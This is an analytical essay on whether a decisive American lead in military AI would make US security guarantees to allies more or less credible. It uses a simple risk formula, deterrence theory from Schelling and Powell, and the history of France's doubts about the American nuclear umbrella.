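# Would a decisive AI lead make a patron's security guarantees more or less believable?

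## What a security guarantee promises, and what a decisive AI lead would be

A security guarantee is a promise by one state, the patron, to defend another. When the patron uses that promise to deter a third state from attacking its ally, strategists call it extended deterrence, as opposed to ordinary deterrence, which is deterring an attack on oneself. The United States has made such promises to more than thirty countries since 1949, and it says it would use nuclear weapons to keep them if necessary. A large American lead in artificial intelligence could change how believable these promises are. It might let the United States limit an adversary's nuclear retaliation, which would make defending an ally less dangerous. It might also make the United States need allies less.

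North Korean missiles can hit any South Korean city, and North Korea is getting better at building ones that can hit American cities too. The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department), describes a "clear and present danger of nuclear attack on the American Homeland". Suppose North Korea destroys a South Korean port with a nuclear weapon, and a US president has to decide whether to retaliate in kind. The port is already lost, and holding back would also do a good deal of damage to his reputation, but retaliating could lead North Korea to destroy Los Angeles. South Korea's safety depends on North Korea expecting him to retaliate anyway.

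The worry is about as old as the long-range missile. Actualno's *Сделката за ядрените оръжия, която може да спаси НАТО* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of an essay by former US ambassador to NATO Ivo Daalder, notes that European allies asked in the 1950s and 1960s whether the United States would risk its own cities for Berlin. Van Hooft's *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) argues that the doubt persists because a war over an ally threatens the ally's survival, and probably the aggressor's, but not the patron's unless it chooses to join in. Allies therefore fear decoupling, in which the patron separates its own security from theirs and lets the war stay on their soil.

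### The terms of the problem

In extended deterrence, a patron has to deter the adversary and also convince the ally that it will be protected, which is called assurance. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 percent to feel safe. The figures were a quip, but the asymmetry makes sense because Moscow has to worry about even a small chance of nuclear war, and Warsaw about even a small chance of facing Russia alone.

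A patron can deter an attack by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, for example with a nuclear strike on Russian bases in reply to an invasion of Estonia. Deterrence by denial means making the attack look likely to fail, for example by placing so many anti-ship missiles on the islands between Japan and the Philippines that an attacker would expect to lose its invasion fleet. A patron needs less nerve to carry out denial, because its forces would be fighting a battle they hope to win, whereas punishment would mean starting an exchange of strikes that could leave its own cities in ruins.

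How bad that ending would be depends on the adversary's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could still hit back. Missile submarines on patrol are the standard example, because an attacker cannot destroy a submarine it cannot find. A counterforce attack targets such forces and their command, including silos, submarine bases and bunkers, rather than cities. Damage limitation means reducing the harm from retaliation by destroying some missiles on the ground with counterforce attacks and shooting down some of the rest with missile defence. When neither side can do this to any useful extent, the two are in mutual vulnerability. The United States and Russia are in that position today, because either could strike first and still lose most of its large cities.

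Mutual vulnerability is acceptable to a state that only wants to protect itself, but it is a problem for a patron. Van Hooft quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who argues that mutual deterrence "negates extended deterrence by definition" because a guarantee requires a willingness to use nuclear weapons first. "By definition" seems too strong, since an adversary that sees even a modest chance of nuclear war over an ally may decide to leave the ally alone. Still, Betts identifies a real weakness, and American governments evidently saw it too. Van Hooft lists their responses. They stationed thousands of troops on allied soil, so that an attack on the ally would kill Americans. They built conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons, which gave a president options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. They also kept looking for ways to make the United States less vulnerable,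 through missile defence, counterforce and attacks on enemy command systems.

An AI lead would have opposing effects on these measures. It could give the president better options and make the country less vulnerable, but the same machines could make the troops look unnecessary.

### What the treaties say

Security guarantees are vaguer than most people assume. The North Atlantic Treaty declares that an attack on one member is an attack on all, but it leaves open what each member must do in response, and the Pacific treaties are no more specific.

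| Ally | Treaty | What the United States undertakes after an armed attack | Where the nuclear promise appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members | North Atlantic Treaty (1949), Article 5 | "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force" | Alliance strategy documents, the Nuclear Planning Group, US bombs at European bases |
| Japan | Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security (1960), Article V | to "act to meet the common danger", following its constitutional processes | Joint statements, a regular Extended Deterrence Dialogue |
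| South Korea | Mutual Defense Treaty (1953), Article III | the same formula | The Washington Declaration of 2023, the Nuclear Consultative Group |
| Australia | ANZUS Treaty (1951), Article IV | the same formula | Policy statements by the two governments |

None of the four texts mentions nuclear weapons, and none obliges the United States to fight. American negotiators wanted that freedom because the Senate was unwilling to let a treaty commit the country to war in advance. The decision therefore remains with whoever is president when an ally is attacked, and with Congress if the president asks it to decide.

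The nuclear part of the promise rests on declarations, joint planning and hardware. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026), by a former deputy head of the agency that builds American warheads, gives the history of the hardware. By 1966 the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in western Europe, and it had around 1,000 in South Korea at the mid-1960s peak. It withdrew the last hundred or so from South Korea under a 1991 arms-reduction initiative. A much smaller number of bombs remains in Europe under American control, and allied pilots there train to drop them. The only American nuclear weapons now deployed in the Indo-Pacific are aboard ballistic missile submarines. Polish or German officials can therefore visit a base, while Japanese officials have to trust in submarines that are designed to stay hidden.

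Because the treaties leave so much to judgment, allies listen closely to what presidents say. In early December 2026, weeks after Russian missiles had come down in Poland, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he was committed to defending NATO allies under Article 5. According to N1's *Trumpa pitali hoće li Washington braniti saveznike u NATO-u*, he answered that they know what has to happen, then turned to how much more the allies now spend. UNN's *Will the US go to war with Russia* also reported no direct answer. However, the office of Poland's president said that Trump had reaffirmed Article 5 to him by phone on 29 November. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance deliberately keeps some ambiguity about the article. That may be good deterrence, since Moscow cannot work out exactly how much it could get away with, but it is poor assurance, for the reason Healey gave.

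Russia and China, like the United States, have promised to defend other countries. In their 2024 treaty, Russia and North Korea each promise the other military help "with all means in its possession" if it comes under attack. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of the same year also covers attacks on Belarus, where Russia has placed nuclear weapons. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, with similarly sweeping language, but it also says it would never use nuclear weapons first, which limits what it could threaten on a partner's behalf. If China took a decisive lead in AI, North Korea would have to ask whether it could still rely on China's promise, as South Korea asks about the American one.

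### The 2026 National Defense Strategy

Van Hooft writes that the current American strategy keeps the promise of extended nuclear deterrence to NATO, but Creedon finds "basically nothing" in it on the subject. Creedon is right about the text, which contains neither the phrase "extended deterrence" nor "nuclear umbrella". Its main passage on nuclear forces falls under the heading of defending the US homeland. That passage promises to modernise the arsenal, with attention to "deterrence and escalation management", and declares that the United States will never be open to nuclear blackmail. The document mentions Russia's arsenal, the world's largest, as something Moscow could use against the American homeland. It mentions Japan only as a country that North Korea threatens, and does not mention Australia.

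The strategy divides the work of defence between the United States and its allies. European allies are to lead the "conventional defense" of their own continent, while American help becomes "more limited", though still critical. Creedon reads the word "conventional" as a hint that the nuclear part stays American. That reading is reasonable, but it rests on one adjective, which is missing from the passage on Korea. South Korea is to take primary responsibility for "deterring North Korea", a nuclear-armed state, with the same limited support. Creedon hopes that nobody in Seoul takes this as an invitation to build a bomb. She has heard that the classified version may have more on nuclear matters, but that would do little to help an ally persuade its own public.

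The explicit promise came three weeks later, in a speech to NATO's defence ministers on 12 February. Colby said, "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent" (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported the same words. Van Hooft's footnote cites this speech alongside the strategy, which probably explains the disagreement. Colby did not mention nuclear weapons when he spoke to NATO's governing council in August, in a second speech published as *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*. His subject was a review of American bases and forces in Europe, so the omission may mean little.

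The United States reassured South Korea through the Nuclear Consultative Group, where the two countries discuss nuclear planning. Prokerala's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea denuclearisation* (2026) reported that at the group's sixth meeting, held in Seoul in June, both sides agreed to continue its work "to strengthen the alliance and extended deterrence". In December, The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) announced another round of talks for the following week. The alarming reading of the Korea passage therefore looks wrong as a description of policy. But an allied government would still notice that the strategy leaves out the commitment, that officials keep restating it in meetings, and that their successors could stop.

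### Three grades of AI lead

Whether a decisive AI lead would make a patron's security guarantees more or less believable depends on what "decisive" means. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an adversary has 100 nuclear warheads that can reach the patron.

With a conventional lead, the patron wins non-nuclear fights more easily. Its drones are better and more numerous, its staffs plan faster, and its analysts find targets sooner. The patron can therefore do more for its ally before anyone uses nuclear weapons, but escalation is as dangerous to it as ever because all 100 of the adversary's warheads can still reach it.

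With a damage-limiting lead, the patron could find and destroy perhaps 80 of the 100 warheads before launch and intercept 12 of the remaining 20. Eight would land, which would be the worst day in the patron's history. The country would probably survive, though it might not if all 100 landed.

With a disarming lead, the patron could expect almost no retaliation, perhaps one warhead or none. But nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, so a president would be acting on a forecast, and the adversary might forecast a different result.

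Each grade describes one state's lead over another particular state. A patron could have a damage-limiting lead over North Korea, which has a small arsenal, but not over Russia. The grades also describe deployed forces, whereas most talk of an "AI lead" is about whose models score best on tests.

American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones by a margin that depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It compared the dates at which each side's models reached the same level on a composite of many benchmarks. The gap looked tiny in Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, which used a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. The top American model scored 1.7 percent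 higher than the top Chinese one in February 2025, down from 9.3 percent in January 2024. Such figures go out of date quickly, and they exclude laboratories' unreleased models. They also come from tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, and don't measure military uses such as tracking submarines.

A lead of a few months in AI models is not yet a military lead. To use a better model to destroy a missile launcher, the patron needs sensors that can see the launcher, links that carry the data, weapons within reach, and commanders who trust the result enough to act on it. Armed forces acquire these things slowly. Creedon notes that the newest American bomb for Europe, a modernised version of an old design, took ten years and about $10 billion, and that the Navy's planned nuclear cruise missile is due by 2032. After seven months, a follower has roughly the model that the leader had,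 and the leader has barely started to buy the equipment. Meanwhile, falling behind in AI does not by itself weaken the adversary's deterrent, since its submarine warheads remain as effective as before as long as nobody finds the submarines.

A small lead in AI models might still become a large lead in military forces. Some military uses of AI, such as breaking into computer networks or searching satellite images, are mostly software and could spread through a force in weeks. If AI systems also took over much of AI research, a seven-month lead might grow instead of shrinking, and weapons development might speed up too. This is conjecture, though, and official plans are more modest. The 2026 strategy mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about arms production. It does give priority to Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States that is meant to defeat large barrages.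 That is an ambition to limit damage, whether or not AI has much to do with it.

No state is known to hold a decisive AI lead of any grade over a major nuclear power. Gaining one over China, the case that matters most to America's Pacific allies, is also getting harder, since Creedon's figures suggest China could have 1,500 nuclear weapons by the mid-2030s.

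## How to set out the patron's decision, with numbers

An AI lead would matter to an ally because of its effect on one decision, which is whether the patron's president goes to war when someone attacks the ally. The lead would push that decision in several directions at once, and a formula makes them easier to keep track of. The patron defends the ally if

V > C + pL

V is what saving the ally is worth to the patron, compared with letting it fall. It includes trade, military bases and the damage to its reputation that the patron avoids by not standing aside. C is what the patron loses by fighting the conventional war. L is what it loses if the war ends in nuclear strikes on the patron, and p is the chance that it does. The units don't matter as long as V, C and L share them.

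Rearranging the formula gives the patron's tolerable risk, the highest chance of nuclear attack that it would accept to defend the ally:

p* = (V − C) / L

If p* is above 1, it counts as 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If it is below zero, the patron stays out of the war even when it faces no nuclear risk.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, derives nearly the same quantity and calls it resolve. A state gains w if it prevails, loses s if it gives in and loses d if it suffers a nuclear attack. It will run a risk r as long as w(1 − r) − dr is at least −s, so the largest risk it will run is (w + s)/(w + d). The numerator is the gap between winning and giving in, which corresponds to V, and the denominator is the gap between winning and disaster, which corresponds to L. Powell counts the loss from the conventional war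 separately, and in his illustrations he sets it at 1 percent of America's nuclear loss.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, except that the starting ratio of C to L follows Powell's.

| Patron's position | V | C | L | Tolerable risk (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI lead | 5 | 1 | 100 | 4% |
| Conventional lead | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Damage-limiting lead | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 22.5% |
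| Damage-limiting lead, ally worth less | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 7.5% |
| Damage-limiting lead, ally worth much less | 1.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 4% |
| Disarming lead | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% (the cap) |

The formula assumes that the defence works. On that assumption, a conventional lead hardly changes p*, because halving the cost of the war is a very small saving compared with losing the patron's cities. The lead matters more if the defence might fail. Suppose the patron had only a 60 percent chance of saving the ally. V would in effect be 3 and the tolerable risk 2 percent. If better drones and faster planning raised the chance to 90 percent, V would be 4.5 and, with C at 0.5, the tolerable risk would double to 4 percent.

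The damage-limiting lead makes a much bigger difference. If only 8 of the adversary's 100 warheads get through, L falls only to 20, because the adversary would probably aim its remaining warheads at the largest cities. Tolerable risk then rises more than fivefold. But the same lead might make the ally less useful, and if V fell from 5 to 1.3, the patron would be no more willing to take risks than before it had any lead. That is a large fall, about three quarters, and whether it is plausible depends on what the patron wanted the ally for.

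With a disarming lead, nuclear risk hardly constrains the patron, and the answer depends on whether V exceeds C. A patron that puts V at 0.4 would not fight a war costing 0.5, however safe its own cities were. Setting L at 1 may be too optimistic, however. Powell cites a calculation by the physicist Steve Fetter that a 20-kiloton weapon, on a sparsely populated city without civil defence, would kill 40,000 people and injure as many again. The death toll is roughly that of Americans in the Korean War, so counting such a strike as equal to a conventional war is defensible. But many modern warheads are far more powerful, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought a decision leading to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". A president who agreed with Bundy might put L at 10, which makes tolerable risk 45 percent.

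These examples concern a decision to join a conventional war. For a president deciding whether to avenge a nuclear strike on a South Korean port, the formula would be the same, but p would be far higher, perhaps 40 percent. On these numbers, a damage-limiting lead would then be too small for him to choose retaliation.

### Threats that leave something to chance

The formula treats p as given, but the two sides partly choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked how a state could threaten a war that would ruin it as well, and answered that it could threaten a risk of such a war. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

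Schelling's illustration is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Nobody would believe that the driver would hit a tree on purpose, but the hitchhiker knows that at high speed he might hit one by accident. The driver can only make this threat by starting to carry it out, so he is in danger too until the hitchhiker gives in.

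A limited war over an ally works in a similar way. The fighting could lead to nuclear war even if neither government intends it, perhaps through a false alarm or a commander who panics. Schelling therefore thought of American forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war. That chance grew as the Russians advanced from one wire to the next. He saw an advantage in threatening, say, a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the enemy misjudged the threat and attacked anyway, the patron would still have nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding one.

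One in twenty is 5 percent, slightly more than the patron in the example would accept without a lead or with only a conventional one. With a damage-limiting lead, it would accept well over 5 percent, so it could make Schelling's threat.

Powell turned the idea into a game in which two states let the danger mount until one gives in or events get out of control. He compares it to an auction in which the states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to bear more risk prevails, but both run whatever risk has built up by the time one quits. If everyone knows which state would hold out longer, there is no crisis, because the less determined state would be running a risk for nothing. Crises occur when each thinks the other might give in first.

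Tolerable risk is therefore a maximum, and states usually stop well below it. In Powell's example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Holding on longer would make it somewhat more likely to win, but the added risk of a nuclear attack would outweigh that gain. A president with a p* of 22.5 percent would therefore not normally run a risk that high, but that p* would let him outlast an adversary with a lower one.

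Powell was writing about missile defence, but his argument applies to anything that reduces L. With a shield, the United States acts as if it were more resolute. It intervenes more often and its adversary backs down more often, although both effects are small until the shield is very good. The chance of a nuclear attack on the United States also rises. Without a shield, the United States gives way early to a very determined adversary, because that adversary clearly cares more about the outcome. A fairly good shield makes it unclear who will give way, so both sides hold on for longer. In Powell's illustration, the shield has to be virtually flawless before an attack becomes less likely than with no shield.

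This result holds even if no one overestimates the shield. The United States ends up better off on balance by accepting more danger. Powell describes his parameters as only suggestive, and the peak comes earlier if the adversary is less determined. Still, his model gives a reason to expect that a damage-limiting lead would make both a guarantee more believable and a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

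### How a lead could change the risk itself

An AI lead could also lower p by ending the war sooner. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war in which each day brings another chance of a nuclear accident. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, so they run more risk. When the nuclear risk in his model is small, it is roughly proportional to the defender's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing. Raising the defender's chance of victory from 50 to 90 percent therefore cuts the risk by nearly two thirds, for example from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

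But Schram holds the daily danger constant no matter how the stronger side wins. He says in a footnote that future work should consider bigger first strikes and faster decisions, either of which might raise the danger. An AI lead could easily involve both. If the adversary learned that the patron could destroy 80 of its 100 warheads before launch, it might put its missiles on alert, authorize local commanders to fire them, or fire first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958) examines how such fears might compound as each side worries about the other's fears.

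Suppose this fear raises p from 3 percent to 25 percent. With a damage-limiting lead, the patron would tolerate a risk of up to 22.5 percent, so it stays out. Without the lead, it would tolerate only 4 percent, but the adversary would be calmer and the actual risk would be 3 percent, so the patron would go to war. The lead therefore leaves the ally worse off. How much p would rise depends largely on how many weapons the adversary expects to keep.

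The patron could try to avoid the problem by using its lead narrowly, for example by sinking an invasion fleet and leaving missile bases alone. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent, provided the operation would work and stay within the escalation limits that the threatening state wants. The difficulty is a "power-risk tradeoff", in which whatever puts pressure on the opponent also makes escalation more likely. An adversary under attack from faster machines might also be unable to tell that the patron meant to spare its missile bases. The same tradeoff restrains attackers. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side. A believable guarantee might therefore make an attack smaller even if it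 failed to prevent it.

### Why the ally needs more convincing than the adversary

A simple calculation can produce both figures in Healey's rule, the 5 percent that would deter Moscow and the 95 percent that the Europeans needed. Suppose the adversary would gain 1 by seizing the ally and lose 19 in a war with the patron. At a 5 percent chance of war, its expected gain and expected loss are equal, and at any higher chance it should expect to lose by attacking. Now suppose the ally would lose 20 if abandoned but only 1 by choosing an alternative, such as building its own bomb or making a deal with the adversary. If an attack is coming, the ally should choose the alternative once it puts the chance of abandonment above 5 percent, which means its confidence in the patron has fallen below 95 percent. If it thinks an attack is unlikely, it can accept more doubt.

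The ally and the adversary are mainly estimating V, since neither can see into the president's mind. Suppose they think V could be anywhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and that p is 3 percent. Without a lead, the patron fights if V is above 4, so its guarantee is 60 percent credible. A damage-limiting lead raises that to 89 percent, and a disarming lead raises it to about 95 percent. By Healey's standard, the adversary is deterred even without a lead, but only the disarming lead satisfies the ally. If the lead also made everyone think that V was between 0 and 4, the guarantee would be only about 73 percent credible with a damage-limiting lead. That is still higher than the 60 percent without a lead, but an ally that wanted 95 percent would still worry.

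In *Healey is Wrong*, Santoro and Glosserman (2016) argued that the rule had stopped working. They found that America's allies trusted it to respond but doubted that China, Russia and North Korea believed it would. A Japanese participant in one of their discussions was confident that America would retaliate but took little comfort from it: "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." This is a good objection to treating a promise of revenge as protection. However, their claim that allies felt reassured has held up poorly. According to RUSI's *NATO 3.0*, a commentary from a London defence institute, American officials seem eager to persuade Europeans that the nuclear guarantee is unchanged, which suggests that Europeans are not already convinced.

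In Schram's model, deterrence requires both that the adversary find war too costly and that the defender be willing to fight. When both sides value the territory highly, as with West Germany in the Cold War, the defender is usually willing to fight, and extra nuclear risk helps by frightening the attacker. When neither side values it much, extra risk mainly frightens the defender, which the attacker can exploit. A lead that lowered V and raised p could therefore move an ally from the better situation to the worse one.

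### What the numbers leave out

No president will work out p* during a crisis. The formula shows which considerations matter and how much one has to change to offset another, but it can't predict what a particular person will do. McDermott and a co-author argue in the journal *International Security* that leaders differ in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions. Two presidents with the same forces and interests might therefore make opposite choices.

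V is also hard to observe, even for the patron. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, writes that Donald Trump's statements of support for NATO give little guidance about what he would do in a crisis. Past crises are not much help in estimating p, either. Schelling compares a state that has come through a crisis to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and learned very little about whether the game is safe.

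Deterrence also depends on what the adversary believes, which may be wrong. If the patron keeps its best capabilities secret, its p* may rise without the adversary noticing, and the adversary may attack an ally that the patron would now defend. If the patron advertises them, the adversary may overestimate them and put its missiles on alert against a disarming strike that the patron could not carry out.

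## A first test: would Washington have traded New York for Paris?

France is the best-documented case of an ally that stopped believing its patron. It joined NATO in 1949 under American protection, argued openly in the early 1960s that the United States might not come to its defense, and built its own nuclear force. Vipin Narang, who worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, told Schneider (2025) that of America's 34 or 35 formal allies, only France had chosen to build the bomb because it thought the American nuclear umbrella wasn't credible.

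The evidence supports only part of the simple story that Paris stopped expecting Washington to fight a nuclear war on its behalf because the Soviet Union had become able to destroy New York. If that story is right, pL grew until it outweighed V − C, and an AI lead that shrank L might make such guarantees believable again.

### From invulnerability to Sputnik

When twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. It tested one that August, but until the mid-1950s it had few bombers that could reach American cities. The United States therefore had something close to a disarming lead. It could promise to answer an invasion of Europe with nuclear strikes and expect little damage at home.

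French confidence in the United States suffered badly in 1956, when American cities were still fairly safe from Soviet attack. Britain and France, together with Israel, attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal, and the Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. American officials warned Moscow against attacking, but they also refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to stop, and France could not carry on alone. French ministers learned that Washington could put a low value on something Paris thought vital, so their doubt concerned V in the formula.

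The doubt about L grew after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had developed to carry warheads to the United States. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's nominee for secretary of state, added to the doubt in April 1959 when he told a Senate committee that he could not conceive of a president entering "an all-out nuclear war" unless the United States itself was in danger of devastation, or moves to devastate it had begun.

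Greek politicians complained about Herter's remark, and the office of NATO's secretary general asked for the text. Herter explained himself that July in the U.S. State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassies* in NATO countries. He had been answering hypothetical questions about whether the shooting down of an American aircraft might start a nuclear war, and had not meant to qualify the guarantee. But the Eisenhower Presidential Library's *Christian Herter Papers*, a guide to his archive, describes him as believing that the United States had overemphasised nuclear weapons and neglected limited war. His remark may have been closer to his real opinion than the department wanted allies to think.

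Herter told diplomats not to speculate about what the United States would do in a particular war. They were to quote Eisenhower's 1957 promise to help any NATO member "at once and with all appropriate force", and to mention the Berlin airlift, Korea and other occasions when Americans had stood by their friends. Such occasions were good evidence that the United States cared about its allies. But the Soviet Union could do little harm to American cities during the airlift or when the Korean War began, so neither case showed what a president would do once it could do great harm. More cases like these would have added to the evidence that V was greater than C, but not that V was greater than C + pL.

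### De Gaulle's question

In April 1961, Charles de Gaulle's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, explained the French worry about decoupling over lunch with the American ambassador, who reported the conversation in *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. Couve thought it "entirely unrealistic" to expect the United States to launch strategic nuclear weapons merely because the Soviets were overrunning Germany or France. He expected the two superpowers to use smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield and spare each other's territory. Western Europe might eventually get a "nuclear liberation", but by then little of it would be left.

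De Gaulle made the case to John F. Kennedy on 1 June, during the president's visit to Paris. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he said that NATO had taken shape when the United States had a practical monopoly on nuclear weapons. Now that each superpower could destroy the other, he argued, an American president would find it extremely difficult to use nuclear weapons first. Kennedy replied that defending Europe and defending the United States were the same thing, because America would face certain defeat if an enemy took over Europe's resources and manpower. He said the United States had put troops in Europe so that any attack there would automatically be an attack on the United States.

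"Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," de Gaulle answered, but he asked whether anyone could be certain, and at what point the United States would use the weapons. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know either. The published record does not contain the famous question about trading New York for Paris, although the government still withholds some lines, mostly from Kennedy's replies. Kennedy himself paired the two cities during the Berlin crisis that year. A document collection in the CIA archive (1961) quotes him as saying that those who stood up for Berlin were defending "the freedom of Paris and New York".

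Kennedy also made a good counter-argument by asking why West Germany should trust France if France could not trust America to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. But he had just told Kennedy that France, like the superpowers, would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory directly threatened. France's proximity to West Germany made it more likely to feel threatened by an attack there, but did not guarantee that it would.

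### Why superiority did not settle the matter

The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but de Gaulle said in the closing session on 2 June that it "did not matter who had more, since each can kill the other", according to another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961).

| | United States, 1960 | Soviet Union, 1960 | United States, 1965 | Soviet Union, 1965 |
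|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads of all kinds | 18,600 | 1,600 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| Intercontinental land-based missiles | about 12 | about 4 | about 850 | about 220 |

The American warhead totals come from declassified government figures, and the Soviet totals are later estimates. The table leaves out bombers and submarine missiles, and including them would make the American advantage look even larger. French doubt therefore hardened while the United States had at least five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

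One possible explanation is that Europeans did not know this, as many Americans didn't at first. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, Kennedy's defence secretary recalled that the Air Force and the CIA had produced conflicting estimates of the nuclear balance. The Air Force estimate leaked, and a supposed "missile gap" in Moscow's favour became an issue in the 1960 election. But by late 1961 American officials were saying publicly that the United States was well ahead, and McNamara briefed the allies on American missiles and bombers in his *NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks by Secretary McNamara* (1963). De Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command more than two years after that briefing.

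The formula offers a better explanation. With V at 5 and C at 1, as in the earlier example, the patron's tolerable risk of nuclear war is 4 divided by L, its loss in such a war. If the loss is only 4, the patron can accept any risk. If it is 20, the patron can accept a risk of 20 percent, and if it is 100, only 4 percent. Tolerable risk falls most steeply at the start, when the adversary's force is still small and the patron's advantage is still enormous, so the first few dozen weapons that can reach the patron's cities weaken the guarantee more than the next thousand do.

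American planners reached a similar view of their own position. In September 1963 Kennedy asked whether the United States would suffer unacceptable losses even if it struck the Soviet Union first, and the general who had led the study told him it would.

### Ann Arbor and Nassau

McNamara (1962) tried to solve the problem by damage limitation. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, he proposed that in a nuclear war the alliance should attack the enemy's forces and spare its cities, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy those cities later. The Soviets would then have a strong reason to spare Western cities too. A president who thought this would work could threaten nuclear war to defend Europe without expecting to lose every large American city, although McNamara admitted that "all of us would suffer deeply".

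The plan required one party to control every strike. If France fired at Moscow on its own, the Soviets would have a reason to destroy the cities Washington was trying to save. McNamara said that small nuclear forces operating independently were "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility". He also thought they might tempt an enemy to strike them first. So while the strategy was supposed to make the American promise more believable, Washington was also asking allies to rely on that promise more completely. A patron that gained a damage-limiting lead through AI would have the same reason to dislike its allies' nuclear weapons.

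McNamara also wanted more conventional forces, so that NATO could stop a smaller attack without using nuclear weapons. In Paris, Kennedy had already defended the idea as a way to keep control of weapons spread across many American units. De Gaulle took it to mean that the United States would respond to fewer attacks with nuclear weapons. Both readings were reasonable, because better conventional options make it easier for a patron to join a war, but an ally that counts on punishment can take them as a sign that punishment is less likely.

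At Nassau in December 1962, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles. Britain would assign them to NATO but could take back control when its supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy offered France something similar. According to a French diplomat's account of a conversation (CVCE 2001), Kennedy admitted that France and Britain were not in the same position. France had kept its full independence but was less advanced, and nobody could say when its industry would produce a warhead to fit the missile or a submarine to carry it.

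De Gaulle answered at a press conference on 14 January 1963 that American nuclear power does not necessarily and immediately meet every eventuality that might concern Europe (Courrière, *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*, 1963, radio recording). He refused to put the French force under a joint command and turned down the missiles.

De Gaulle completed the break in March 1966, when he took French forces out of NATO's integrated command and told allied troops to leave France. But he did not leave the alliance. In a letter to President Johnson, reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *Le général de Gaulle retire la France du commandement intégré de l'OTAN*, he said that France would fight beside any ally that suffered an unprovoked attack. *U.S. Will Not Try To Punish De Gaulle*, a February 1963 newspaper report on Papers Past, had already described American bitterness that France could act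 independently only because the American nuclear shield protected it anyway. The complaint had some merit. American divisions in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army whatever de Gaulle did, so he could expect to benefit from the American guarantee even if he doubted that it was certain.

### How a small force was supposed to deter a large one

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* calls the retired air force general Pierre Gallois the chief architect of the French deterrent. Gallois argued that France needed only the ability to destroy more than it was worth to a conqueror, and did not have to match the Soviet Union.

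Suppose that conquering France was worth 10 to Moscow, and that France had a 50 percent chance of retaliating and doing 30 in damage. Moscow's expected loss would be 15, more than its gain, so it should leave France alone. American retaliation might do 300 in damage. But if Moscow saw only a 3 percent chance that an American president would order it for France's sake, the expected loss would be 9, and Moscow would still gain by attacking. A country's own small force could therefore deter an attack better than an ally's much larger one, if the attacker doubted that the ally would use it. François de Rose, a French diplomat, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that a general, apparently Gallois, went around explaining this strategy of "the weak to the strong" and convinced some politicians.

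Time's *France* reported that de Gaulle's first plan would cost $1.3 billion over five years and buy 50 medium-range bombers, a handful of missiles and one nuclear submarine. Members of parliament objected that this would be expensive and still leave France far behind the superpowers. Gallois could reply that France didn't need to catch up, but his argument required a force that could survive an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, argues that deterrence is not automatic and that its conditions are especially hard to meet for forces based close to the enemy. If a surprise attack could cut the chance of French retaliation to 20 percent, Moscow's expected loss would fall to 6, and it would again expect to gain more than it lost. France's first bombers went on alert in 1964, but it had no missile submarine on patrol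 until the early 1970s.

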